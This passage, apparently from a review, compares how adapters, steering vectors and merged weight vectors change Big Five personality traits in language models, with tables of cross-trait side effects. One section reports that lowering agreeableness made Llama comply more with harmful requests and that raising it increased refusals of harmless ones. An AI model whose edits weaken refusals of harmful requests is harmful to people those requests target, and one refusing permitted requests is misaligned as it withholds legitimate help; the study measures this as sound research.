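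For this pair on Llama, the combined model scored close to the model with the suppressor alone on conscientiousness, and close to the model with the amplifier alone on extraversion. If the effects are additive, each adapter had little influence on the other's target. The steering results for a similar pair partly agree. In the earlier Llama model, editing extraversion barely moved conscientiousness, but editing conscientiousness moved extraversion by about a point.

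The conscientiousness score may have stayed stable only because the suppressor alone takes the trait close to the bottom of the scale, so the second adapter can't lower it much further, whatever its side effects. Repeating the combination with the suppressor at half strength would test this.

Openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict. Neither adapter targeted these traits, so any change in them was a side effect of one or both adapters. A developer can therefore choose adapter strengths from the single-adapter results but should measure these three traits on the combined model.

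Baines and colleagues also combined the openness and neuroticism amplifiers at a range of positive and negative strengths, and found that the two traits moved relatively independently. This is surprising, given how far openness steering moved neuroticism in the interference study. The adapters may have done better because their constitutions include an instruction to hold the other trait steady, but nobody has tested the same adapters without that instruction.

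### An adapter with no target trait

Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter using the same procedure. Its constitution instructed the model not to vary on any of the five traits, but the adapter still changed the model's behaviour.

The clearest case was how often the model apologised for a mistake it hadn't made, after a user wrongly objected to a correct answer. On Llama, the control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Without the control, a reader would naturally have attributed the amplifier's whole effect to agreeableness.

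It isn't clear what caused the change. A model trained on descriptions of itself as steady and unvarying may become noticeably bland, which is itself a personality. Training on its own reflections could also change how it talks, whatever the constitution contains. Two more controls would help separate these explanations, one with an unrelated constitution and one without the self-reflection step.

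It is useful to report an edit's effect relative to both the unedited model and the control. Suppose an agreeableness amplifier lowers neuroticism by 0.8 points from the unedited score and the control lowers it by 0.5. Only 0.3 points of the fall are specific to the amplifier, but a developer who installs it gets the full 0.8.

The high-minus-low contrast would hide a shift of this kind, because the amplifier and the suppressor both contain it. Baines and colleagues found an example with a trait outside the Big Five. They had Llama hold 2,500 simulated conversations and answer 72 two-way questions after each, then used factor analysis to find four traits in the answers, including initiative and epistemic caution. When they trained an amplifier and a suppressor for initiative, both adapters lowered epistemic caution.

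### Personality vectors from fine-tuned models

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, edited the same Llama model with a simpler recipe and found a much larger shared effect. They fine-tuned one copy of the model for each end of each trait, then subtracted the original weights:

φ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

The result is a personality vector φ, a list of changes to the model's weights. Adding αφ to a model's weights merges the personality into the model, and α sets the strength, as s does for an adapter.

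The training data came from *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 100,000 dialogues with 10,000 for each end of each trait. Li and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogues gave models a personality more effectively than DPO did, so Sun and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning.

That choice may have made the edits less selective. Ordinary fine-tuning makes everything about the example dialogues more likely, including their length, informality and frequent talk about feelings. DPO cancels out many of these features when both answers come from the same teacher. A method that moves the target trait further can therefore also move everything else more, and comparing only target scores would miss this.

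Sun and colleagues interviewed the models with the Big Five Inventory, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers merged each vector at 20 strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0. Strength correlated above .9 with the target trait's score, and agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. With NPTI, which changes selected neurons, they ranged only from 3.0 to 4.2.

Sun and colleagues' main results for single vectors cover only the target trait, but some of the printed answers suggest how other traits might have moved. The team merged the high-extraversion vector into a model trained to play Beethoven, which had described itself as shy. Its extraversion score rose from 2.4 to 3.9, and its new answer to a question about shyness included "I am a master of my craft. I am a genius." This sounds more arrogant than sociable, so agreeableness may well have fallen.

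Part of that change may come from weakening the Beethoven training rather than from the extraversion vector. Sun and colleagues added the Beethoven training at 0.6 of its full strength and the extraversion vector at 1.4. Merging the Beethoven training at 0.6 with no personality vector would show how much of his shyness disappears without the vector.

They also observed that raising neuroticism too far can make the model slightly aggressive, as lowering agreeableness can. Aggression is a sign of low agreeableness, so this is probably another case of traits moving together, though they don't quantify it.

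### Why subtracting a vector lowered every score

Sun and colleagues tested whether subtracting a trait vector from the original model produces the opposite trait, using all ten vectors at a strength of −1. If the extraversion vectors contained only extraversion, subtracting the high one would make the model introverted and subtracting the low one would make it extraverted. Each row below shows the scores for one trait after adding or subtracting that trait's own vectors.

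| Trait | Unedited | High vector added | Low vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

In the last column of the paper's table, subtracting a low-trait vector left all five scores below the unedited ones, by between 0.05 (extraversion) and 0.82 (neuroticism). This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the subtraction as increasing the score. The description is correct only in comparison with subtracting the high-trait vector, which lowered every score further.

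A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose the two vectors for a trait share a component c and differ in a component t that carries the trait:

φ(high) = c + t

φ(low) = c − t

Subtracting the high vector changes the weights by −c − t, and subtracting the low vector changes them by −c + t. The trait component t has opposite signs, as intended, but both edits also remove c.

If the scores respond roughly in proportion, the average of the two changes estimates the effect of losing c, and half their difference estimates the effect of t. For openness, the changes are −1.96 and −0.80, so losing c lowers the score by 1.38 points and the effect of t is 0.58 points. Losing c has the larger effect for all five traits. The difference between the last two columns is only 16% to 55% as large as the difference between the two columns for added vectors. Subtraction therefore moved each trait in the right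 direction relative to its opposite, but the effect was weak and a larger general fall in scores hid it.

Neuroticism fell along with the four desirable traits, which is the best clue to what the shared component c contains. If the judge had simply rated the answers unfavorably, neuroticism would have risen. Sun and colleagues report that the models began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings." An answer like that shows little of any trait, so a judge would plausibly score it low on all five. The shared component probably includes the habit of talking like a person with feelings, which every set of training dialogues would teach.

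The added vectors don't neatly mirror this. On average across the high and low vectors, adding them raised extraversion and neuroticism but lowered openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Part of the mismatch arises because openness and agreeableness started at 4.24, near the top of the scale, and had little room to rise. The two-component model describes the edit only roughly.

The weights also suggest that the vectors share a large component. Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 across the ten vectors. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of ρ, their shared component accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of each one's squared length. If the high and low vectors for a trait had a cosine of 0.3, that share would be 65%, leaving 35% for everything that distinguishes high from low.

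In the adapters that Baines and colleagues trained, by contrast, every amplifier had a negative cosine with its own suppressor, so the part that differs between the two is larger than the part they share. Reversing an adapter also worked better. On Gemma 3 27B, running the neuroticism amplifier backwards reduced frustration about as much as the suppressor did. Amplifiers and suppressors were most clearly opposed when the teacher had written both answers in each pair, which supports the idea that the paired answers cancel much of what the edits share.

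Some of the change shared by all the adapters remained. Baines and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions along which a set of points varies, on the ten adapters and the unedited model. The last of the ten directions, which accounts for the least variation, separated the unedited model from all the adapters. The shared change could still be large, because a direction on which only one of eleven points stands apart accounts for little variation even when the distance is large. When Baines and colleagues tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this direction, the adapters lost their target traits.

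A developer who has both vectors for a trait can remove the shared component earlier, by merging half their difference:

θ′ = θ + α(φ(high) − φ(low)) / 2

In the simple model, this leaves only t. The steering vector that worked best for Blas and colleagues was built the same way, but from activations instead of weights. The weight version would share that vector's weakness, because it also keeps any off-target difference between the two sets of dialogues.

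### Merging all five traits at once

Sun and colleagues then merged five vectors into each model, one high or low vector per trait. They built all 32 combinations at four strengths from 0.1 to 0.4, for a total of 128 models. The table shows the correlation between a trait's intended strength and its measured score.

| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
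|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | .54 | .88 | .96 | .91 | .88 | .83 |
| NPTI (neurons) | .73 | .30 | .49 | .69 | −.07 | .43 |
| Plain addition | .55 | .69 | .69 | .53 | .42 | .58 |
| Addition with DaRE | .55 | .77 | .71 | .64 | .56 | .65 |
| TIES-Merging | .52 | .70 | .68 | .54 | .45 | .58 |
| TIES-Merging with DaRE | .56 | .73 | .70 | .59 | .54 | .62 |

Control was clearly worse with merged vectors than with a single vector, for which the correlation was above .9. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to interference, because the vectors overlap and may disturb one another.

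The narrower range of strengths could lower the correlations by a similar amount without any interference. The strength of a single vector went up to 2.0, while that of each merged vector stopped at 0.4. The same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when strength varies less. If scores rise linearly with strength and the low vectors count as negative strengths, a correlation of .95 over the wide range becomes about .57 over the narrow one. Recalculating the single-vector correlations using only strengths up to 0.4 would make the comparison fair.

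The same problem affects the comparison with prompting, which did best on average. The prompts ranged from "a bit" to "very", so they could cover strong traits that the merged vectors didn't.

DaRE, a method meant to reduce interference, improved the average from .58 to .65. It drops half of each vector's entries at random and doubles the rest. This halves the expected cosine between two vectors, but only because each vector becomes longer. The expected sum of the five vectors stays the same, including whatever they share. TIES-Merging, which removes small changes and resolves sign conflicts, made almost no difference on its own. The gain from DaRE is therefore hard to take as proof that overlap caused the problem.

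Merging five vectors may be hard for a different reason, which is that they share a component. At a strength of 0.4 each, the merged model gets 0.4 of each trait component, but the five shared components add up to 2.0. This would fit the finding that instruction-following deteriorated once the five strengths totalled more than 2.0. Baines and colleagues report a similar limit for Llama, where combinations of five adapters were more likely to lose accuracy on MMLU above a total strength of about 2. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two kinds of edit needn't be equally strong at the same setting.

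The 128 models contain most of what a cross-trait table needs, because every combination of high and low vectors occurs once at each strength. To find how the agreeableness vectors affect neuroticism, an analyst would take the 32 models at one strength and calculate

average neuroticism of the 16 high-agreeableness models − average neuroticism of the 16 low-agreeableness models

The other three traits, and neuroticism's own vectors, are evenly balanced between the two groups, so their effects cancel if they are additive. Repeating this for every pair would give all 25 cells without generating any new text.

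The published correlations alone put a rough upper limit on the side effects. In this balanced design, side effects from the other four vectors scatter a trait's scores and lower its correlation with the intended strength. If they were the only source of scatter, a correlation of .58 would mean that each of the other vectors typically moved the trait about 0.7 times as much as its own vector did. The true figure is probably lower, because noise and the shared component also cause scatter.

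### Refusals and frustration

Trait scores miss some of the changes a developer would care about most. Baines and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B unsolvable problems and scored its frustration over eight turns. The neuroticism amplifier increased frustration and the suppressor reduced it, as the trait's definition would suggest. The control adapter also had some effect on frustration.

Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply more often with harmful requests from the CoCoNot benchmark, even though the constitution counts compliance as part of agreeableness. The constitution also includes altruism and concern for others in the trait, and these may have mattered more when the request could hurt someone. *PERSONA*'s agreeableness vectors had little effect on harmful compliance, but they also barely changed agreeableness itself.

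On WildJailbreak, which mixes disguised harmful requests with harmless ones, the agreeableness amplifier made Llama refuse more of both kinds. The conscientiousness amplifier alone changed both refusal rates only slightly. Combined at suitable strengths, the two amplifiers reduced compliance with harmful requests with little increase in refusals of harmless ones.

Adding a second adapter is a practical way to cancel an unwanted change from the first, but it doesn't make either adapter more selective, and the second brings its own changes in the other traits. Baines and colleagues chose the pair after seeing how individual adapters behaved on the same benchmark, so a new set of requests would test the combination better.

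### Where the edit acts

A weight edit's effect depends on the input, so the edit can leave some tasks almost unaffected. Sun and colleagues compared the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. On personality questions, the activations diverged more in the deeper layers, especially after about layer 16. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found no significant difference.

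This kind of selectivity concerns tasks rather than traits. An edit that makes a model more organised can also make it colder without changing how it solves equations, so similar activations on mathematics are not evidence that the edit left the other four traits unchanged.

The adapters may also be simpler than their size suggests. Baines and colleagues trained them at rank 64, then reduced the rank and found that the adapters still changed their target traits strongly at rank 1. A rank-1 correction has the form

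ΔWx = b(a · x)

where x is the matrix's input. It always pushes the output along the same direction b, and the input decides only how hard and with which sign. That is close to activation steering with a strength that varies from token to token.

If one direction per matrix is enough to change the trait, the other 63 might carry some of the side effects, and removing them could reduce those effects. But they might equally carry the detail that keeps the traits separate. Scoring all five traits at each rank, while adjusting the strength to hold the target change constant, would distinguish these possibilities.

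## Which traits rise and fall together

Raising agreeableness usually lowers neuroticism, regardless of the model or editing method. Raising conscientiousness can make a model more or less outgoing, depending on the model and even on how the experimenters built the edit. The other eight pairs of traits are less consistent than the first pair but more consistent than the second.

The table below lists all ten pairs, roughly from most to least consistent. Each cell with two numbers gives two high-minus-low contrasts. The first comes from editing the first-named trait and measuring the second, and the other from the reverse.

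| Pair | Llama-3-8B, steering | Ministral-8B, steering | Models with the human sign (of 13) | Qwen3.5-4B, adapters | Contrasts with the usual sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | −3.11 / −3.13 | −2.33 / – | 9 | −0.43 / +0.29 | 4 of 5 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | +1.25 / +2.44 | +3.00 / +2.22 | | +1.05 / +0.54 | 6 of 6 |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness | +2.56 / +2.78 | +2.00 / +0.56 | 10 | +0.07 / −0.73 | 5 of 6 |
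| Openness, agreeableness | +2.70 / +2.89 | +2.80 / +2.00 | | +0.37 / −0.78 | 5 of 6 |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | −2.00 / −2.50 | −1.56 / – | 1 | −1.38 / −0.73 | 5 of 5 |
| Openness, conscientiousness | +1.90 / +1.44 | +2.30 / +1.11 | | −1.01 / +0.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Openness, neuroticism | −3.00 / −1.38 | −2.50 / – | | +0.29 / −0.05 | 4 of 5 |
| Extraversion, neuroticism | −2.50 / −1.63 | −1.63 / – | | +1.08 / −0.16 | 4 of 5 |
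| Openness, extraversion | +3.00 / +1.88 | +2.70 / +2.38 | 4 | −0.09 / −1.01 | 4 of 6 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | −1.11 / −0.38 | +0.67 / +2.13 | | +0.50 / −1.19 | 3 of 6 |

The two steering columns come from Bhandari and colleagues, who used perpendicular vectors and a five-point scale. The dashes mark the neuroticism edit that failed on Ministral. The column of model counts comes from Blas and colleagues, who tested only four pairs.

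The adapter column is much weaker evidence. It comes from *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), a page on an unpublished project wiki with no named author. The project trained ten adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, from the constitutions that Baines and colleagues wrote for *Persona Cartography*. A judge model then scored 24 open-ended answers per adapter from 1 to 7, with the adapter's identity hidden. Each number comes from one adapter in each direction, and the wiki gives no error bars. The column is still useful because Baines and colleagues charted their own side effects without printing the values.

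The wiki reports each change as a percentage of the room left on the scale, which the table converts to points. The percentages can make an adapter look more selective than it is in points. For example, the openness amplifier raised openness by 68% of the room above its starting score and lowered conscientiousness by 35% of the room below. The unedited model already scored 5.57 on openness, so openness rose only 1.0 point, while conscientiousness fell 1.6 points. By the wiki's percentages, eight of the ten adapters moved their own trait most, but in points only six clearly did, and a seventh tied.

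### The more predictable pairs

Agreeableness and neuroticism have the largest contrasts in the steering experiments. The one contrary value in the table, +0.29, is small, and other versions of the same edit gave the opposite result. The wiki's project also trained adapters on single adjectives and used them to build each edit in three more ways: averaging the relevant adapters' scores, averaging them again after further character training, and merging the adapters' weights. Raising neuroticism lowered agreeableness in all three versions, but they share the same adapters, so they count as only one repeat of the experiment.

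In the study by Blas and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was one of the four models that failed the test for this pair. Yet its close relative, Llama-3-8B, shows the strongest link in the table. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a single wrong sign was enough to fail the test.

Extraversion and agreeableness are the only pair for which all six contrasts agree, but raising agreeableness increases extraversion more reliably than the reverse. Raising agreeableness made the model more extraverted under every treatment of the steering vectors, in all four versions of the adapters, and in *PERSONA*'s experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. Raising extraversion lowered agreeableness in three of the four adapter versions and barely changed it in *PERSONA*.

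Conscientiousness and agreeableness moved together in 10 of 13 models, the highest count in the study by Blas and colleagues. With the adapters, however, raising conscientiousness left agreeableness almost unchanged, and raising agreeableness lowered conscientiousness.

Whether openness and agreeableness rise together seems to depend on the editing method. All the steering contrasts are at least 2 points and stayed positive under every treatment. With adapters, raising agreeableness lowered openness in all four versions. In the version shown in the table, both the amplifier and the suppressor lowered openness, but the amplifier lowered it more. A developer who trains an adapter to raise agreeableness should therefore not expect the increase in openness that a steering vector tends to bring.

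### Where the studies disagree

Conscientiousness and neuroticism have opposite signs in all five measured contrasts and in all four adapter versions, but only one of 13 models passed Blas and colleagues' test. That model, Gemma 3 27B, had relatively few usable trends, so its pass was probably based on very few signs.

The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different kinds of conscientiousness. In the situations Blas and colleagues used, being careful can look like worrying, while the constitution used to train the adapters links carelessness to self-doubt. Someone editing a model can check which applies by asking it both kinds of question.

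Both steered models give the same sign for openness with conscientiousness, openness with neuroticism, and extraversion with neuroticism, while the adapters give mixed signs. But raising conscientiousness raised openness in all four adapter versions. The wiki attributes this mainly to the suppressors, which tended to lower the two traits together, as if the model had become less competent in general.

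Openness and extraversion are near the bottom, which is surprising because their correlation in people is among the strongest. They rose together in both steered models, but in only four of the 13 models in the larger study. Both signs in the adapter column are negative.

The links between traits mostly have the same signs in Bhandari and colleagues' two models but differ in size, although they conclude that the links are largely consistent. Excluding the failed neuroticism edit, 16 off-target contrasts are available for both models. If each contrast is counted as positive when it has the usual sign, the two sets correlate at only .34. Without the effect of conscientiousness on extraversion, the correlation is about zero. Someone editing a model can use another model's table to guess the direction of a side effect, but has to measure its size.

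### Conscientiousness and extraversion

Both contrasts for extraversion and conscientiousness are negative in Llama and positive in Ministral. The signs in each model were the same under all five treatments, so the reversal isn't an artifact of using perpendicular vectors. In Ministral, raising extraversion raised conscientiousness by 1.50 to 2.13 points. Raising conscientiousness raised extraversion by only 0.11 to 1.00 points, and the smallest increase is about what changing one rating of one answer would produce.

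The adapter results are even less settled, since the direction of the effects changes within a single model. With the dedicated adapters, raising conscientiousness made Qwen3.5-4B more extraverted, and raising extraversion made it less conscientious. Both effects were reversed in the three versions built from adjectives.

This may be because the traits are broad. Extraversion covers assertiveness and energy, which can make an answer sound efficient, but also excitement-seeking, which can make it sound careless. A highly conscientious answer might sound confident, or it might sound serious and reserved. The result could then depend on which aspects of each trait the training text emphasized.

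Facet scores would test this explanation. If it is right, raising conscientiousness should increase assertiveness while leaving excitement-seeking unchanged or lower. Until someone runs that test, a developer has no good basis for predicting whether raising conscientiousness will raise or lower extraversion in a new model. Human data are little help because the two traits are only weakly correlated in people.

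### Why both directions need testing

Dividing a contrast by the change in the edited trait shows how far the other trait moves for each point of intended change. For openness and neuroticism in Llama:

- editing openness: −3.00 / 2.90 = −1.03
- editing neuroticism: −1.38 / 3.25 = −0.42

A developer who raises openness by one point can expect neuroticism to fall by 1.00 to 1.13 points, depending on the treatment, while lowering neuroticism by one point should raise openness by only 0.42 to 0.55 points. This asymmetry held across all five treatments, so it doesn't come from one unusual set of vectors.

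Conscientiousness and agreeableness in Ministral are a more extreme case:

- editing conscientiousness: 2.00 / 2.44 = 0.82
- editing agreeableness: 0.56 / 2.78 = 0.20

Making Ministral more organised also makes it much kinder, but the reverse effect is slight. The questions might explain part of this gap, because the judge apparently rated the agreeableness edit on answers to agreeableness questions, which offer few chances to show good planning. However, Llama seems to have answered the same questions, and its figures for the two directions are 0.89 and 0.76, so at least some of the asymmetry comes from Ministral itself.

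These ratios apply across edit strengths only if side effects grow in proportion to the change in the target trait. Blas and colleagues found that they often don't, so the ratios are a poor guide to much weaker edits.

### Three explanations and the signs they predict

Bhandari and colleagues suggest that an edit to one trait is better understood as movement along a broader social axis. Suppose that axis runs from undesirable to desirable. Give openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness a value s of +1, and neuroticism a value of −1. The predicted sign for editing trait A and measuring trait B is then

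sign of Δ(A→B) = s(A) × s(B)

This predicts whether the traits in each of the ten pairs move in the same direction or in opposite directions. If the two human factors, stability and plasticity, are independent of each other, they predict the direction for only the four pairs that Blas and colleagues tested. If the traits themselves were independent, changes in the unedited traits would be small and random in direction.

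| Explanation | Pairs with a predicted sign | Llama, steering | Ministral, steering | Qwen3.5-4B, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One desirable axis | 10 | 18 of 20 correct | 16 of 16 | 11 of 20 |
| Two human factors | 4 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Independent dials | none | about 10 of 20 would fit the axis by chance | about 8 of 16 | about 10 of 20 |

The steering results fit a single axis very well. If each of the 20 signs in Llama were an independent coin toss, 18 or more would match about once in 5,000 tries. This overstates the evidence because the four signs in each row come from the same edit and probably from the same answers. If the signs in a row tend to match or fail together, Llama provides closer to five independent results than 20.

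The two human factors correctly predict the steering signs for four pairs, but the single axis predicts the same signs. The other six pairs are more informative because independent factors would leave their contrasts near zero. Their absolute contrasts average 1.89 points in Llama and 2.04 in Ministral. In people, however, the two factors correlate, and a version that allows for this predicts all ten signs, as the single axis does.

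The size of the changes can still distinguish the two explanations, because the human factors imply larger changes within a group than across groups. In Llama, the average contrast is larger within groups (2.62 points) than across them (1.89). In Ministral, it is slightly smaller within groups (1.92) than across them (2.04). The human grouping may therefore describe Llama, but there is no sign of it in Ministral.

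A judge who likes an answer tends to rate it more favourably on every scale. This halo effect would produce the same signs as the desirable axis even if the edit changed only one trait.

The adapter results suggest when this is most likely. Off-target scores moved in the undesirable direction in 33 of 40 cases, whether the adapter raised or lowered its target. Conscientiousness and openness fell every time they were off-target. These shifts may reflect real damage or a bad impression on the judge, but they occurred in both directions, so the high-minus-low contrast removed much of them. In the earlier Llama experiments, steering in one direction caused most of the damage to fluency, so the subtraction couldn't remove it.

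A halo effect can't be the whole explanation, because conscientiousness and extraversion are negatively linked in Llama. But no one has yet ruled out that it causes much of the agreement on the other nine pairs.

The adapters change each trait more independently than steering does. Their 11 matches out of 20 are about what chance would give, and their leakage ratios, calculated from the converted scores, are 0.43 for extraversion and 0.22 to 0.26 for the other four traits. In the steering experiment on Llama, the ratios ran from 0.50 to 0.91. But the adapters also moved their target traits less, by 20% to 45% of the maximum possible contrast, compared with 72% to 92% for steering. Some of the difference in selectivity could come from the weaker edits alone.

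More selective edits may be possible with traits other than the Big Five. *Personality in weight space*, a companion page to the wiki, describes five directions in the adapters' weights. The Warmth direction moved agreeableness ten times as much as it moved the other four traits on average (a leakage ratio of about 0.10). Fearful withdrawal, the direction closest to neuroticism, moved its main trait only 1.08 times as much as the others (a ratio of 0.93). These tests have the same weaknesses as the wiki's other results, and about 59% of the project's answers stop mid-sentence at the length limit.

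### How independent the studies are

Agreement between studies counts for less when they share training text, models or judges. These overlap a good deal:

| Study | Edited models | Text behind the edit | What scored the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B | BIG5-CHAT | GPT-4o-mini |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | BIG5-CHAT | a GPT model |
| Blas and colleagues | 13 models, 1B to 32B | statements from Llama-3.1-8B | classifiers trained on the same statements |
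| Baines and colleagues | mainly Llama-3.1-8B | answers from a teacher model | a judge checked against people |
| The wiki's dedicated adapters | Qwen3.5-4B | training based on the constitutions by Baines and colleagues | a judge model, apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

If the outgoing speakers in BIG5-CHAT are often kind too, every edit built from those dialogues will tend to link extraversion with agreeableness. Llama and Ministral would then show the same link because their edits were built from the same text, even if the two models represent the traits differently. Repeating the test on both models with vectors built from unrelated text would show how much of the agreement comes from the data.

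The evidence from the 13 models has a similar weakness, because Blas and colleagues built every model's vectors from statements written by Llama-3.1-8B. If Llama portrayed agreeable people as reliable, that association went into every model's vectors, and the classifiers probably learned it too.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the cost. If n results correlate with each other at ρ, they are worth about

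n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 13 models and an assumed correlation of .5, that is 13 / 7, or fewer than two. The real correlation is unknown, and it could be lower, because the models did disagree on most pairs. Disagreement in spite of shared text is in fact good evidence that the models differ.

The adapter results are more independent because they use a different model, judge and kind of training text. They also fit the common pattern worst. Shared data may have created much of the pattern, adapters may be more selective than steering vectors, or 24 answers per adapter may be too few. The existing experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

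Measuring the traits with a questionnaire instead of a judge might change the table again. The wiki's project gave a Big Five questionnaire to 100 of its adapters and compared the answers with the judge's scores. The questionnaire and judge scores correlated at .40 for extraversion and .32 for conscientiousness, but at only .04 for openness and −.15 for agreeableness. Two of the more consistent pairs in the table, openness with agreeableness and conscientiousness with agreeableness, might therefore look quite different on a questionnaire. The unedited model also tended to agree with any statement it read, which makes its questionnaire scores harder to interpret.

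### Three methods on one dataset

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering using a single personality dataset, separate from BIG5-CHAT, which removes differences in data as a source of confusion. The same study also appears under the title *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*.

The original dataset contained only high-trait answers, so Handa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini write a low-trait counterpart to each. The steering vectors used both kinds of answer, while the prompts and adapters used only the high-trait ones. A classifier then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more often or more strongly the edited model showed the target trait.

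| Model and method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | +0.24 | +0.81 | +0.91 | +0.50 | +0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B, adapter | +0.21 | +0.78 | +0.78 | +0.97 | +0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, steering | +0.10 | +0.29 | +0.64 | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompting | +0.17 | +0.83 | +0.94 | +0.32 | +0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B, adapter | +0.06 | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.95 | +1.00 |

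Steering had the weakest effect on Gemma for every trait. The adapters may have had an advantage because their training answers came from the same earlier research as the classifier. The classifier could partly have been recognising the style of that dataset. All these scores are for the target trait, so the study doesn't show which method has the fewest side effects. Handa and colleagues could probably find out by running their classifier for all five traits on the answers they already have.

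Openness changed least under every method. Handa and colleagues say that language models are open by default, which leaves little room for an increase. They also report that conscientiousness contaminates openness vectors. They tried to remove it by keeping only the clearest openness examples, computing the difference between average activations for openness and for conscientiousness, and combining that difference with the original openness vector.

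This correction can overshoot. Suppose the openness and conscientiousness directions have equal length and an overlap (cosine) of 0.5, and the two parts of the new vector get equal weight. The new vector then has no overlap with conscientiousness. But if the original overlap was 0.2, the new overlap is about −0.24, and an edit that made the model slightly more organised may now make it slightly less so. Handa and colleagues don't report the overlap before or after the correction, or the effect on conscientiousness. Even with the corrected vector, openness rose by only 0.10.

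The claim that openness and conscientiousness overlap agrees with the steering results. For each point of openness, conscientiousness rose by 0.66 points in Llama and 0.74 in Ministral. But the dedicated openness adapters on Qwen3.5-4B moved conscientiousness the other way, so subtracting conscientiousness from an openness edit makes sense only after measuring which way conscientiousness moves.

Some of the steering on Gemma may have broken the model. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 45 percentage points when steering towards agreeableness and by 43 when steering towards conscientiousness. Guessing on a four-option test scores 25%, so a model that started below 70% and lost 45 points would end up below chance, probably because many of its answers were unusable. Handa and colleagues, however, describe the text as still coherent. On a test of social bias, steering towards agreeableness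 and towards neuroticism both shifted the score by −29.7. These traits usually move in opposite directions, so the identical shift suggests that general disruption from steering had more effect than the choice of trait.

### What to expect and check for each trait

Steering **openness** had the most side effects of any steering edit except the one that failed. Steering towards openness tends to make a model warmer, livelier and calmer. Conscientiousness rose by about 2 points with steering but fell by 1 with the dedicated adapters, so it is the first trait to check. If the edit lowers openness, it is equally important to check neuroticism, because Llama sounded much more anxious when it was made less open.

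Editing conscientiousness usually moves neuroticism in the opposite direction, although the study with the most models found otherwise. Steering is also likely to make the model more agreeable. Extraversion can't be predicted to move in either direction, so it is the trait to check first. Openness is also worth checking when a suppressor is used. The suppressor for Qwen3.5-4B lowered openness by 1.2 points, perhaps because the model's answers became worse in general.

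When a model is made more **extraverted**, conscientiousness is again the trait most likely to change, and the model may sound more or less organised. The amplifier for Qwen3.5-4B lowered conscientiousness by 1.6 points while raising extraversion by 1.8. Neuroticism is probably the next most likely to change. Steering lowered it, but the amplifier raised it slightly and the suppressor lowered it.

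Agreeableness is the safest trait to edit for someone who mainly needs to predict the direction of the side effects. Either method should lower neuroticism and raise extraversion. The effect on conscientiousness is less certain, since it rose with steering, far more in Llama than in Ministral, but fell with the adapters. Openness also needs checking after a weight edit, because it fell in all four versions.

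An edit to **neuroticism** may barely change it, so that is worth checking first. Most chatbots already score low, and the adapter meant to make Qwen3.5-4B calmer raised its emotional stability by only about 0.2 points while lowering openness by 0.7. If neuroticism did change, conscientiousness probably moved in the opposite direction. Agreeableness is the next trait likely to have changed, since in Llama it changed almost as much as neuroticism did.

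When the check finds an unwanted change, adding a second edit to cancel it may not work. When the wiki's project tested ten mixtures of edits, the results differed from the sum of the separate effects by about half the predicted change. Edits that reinforced each other combined well, but opposing ones didn't, and a correction is usually an opposing edit. The editor should score all five traits again after adding a correction.
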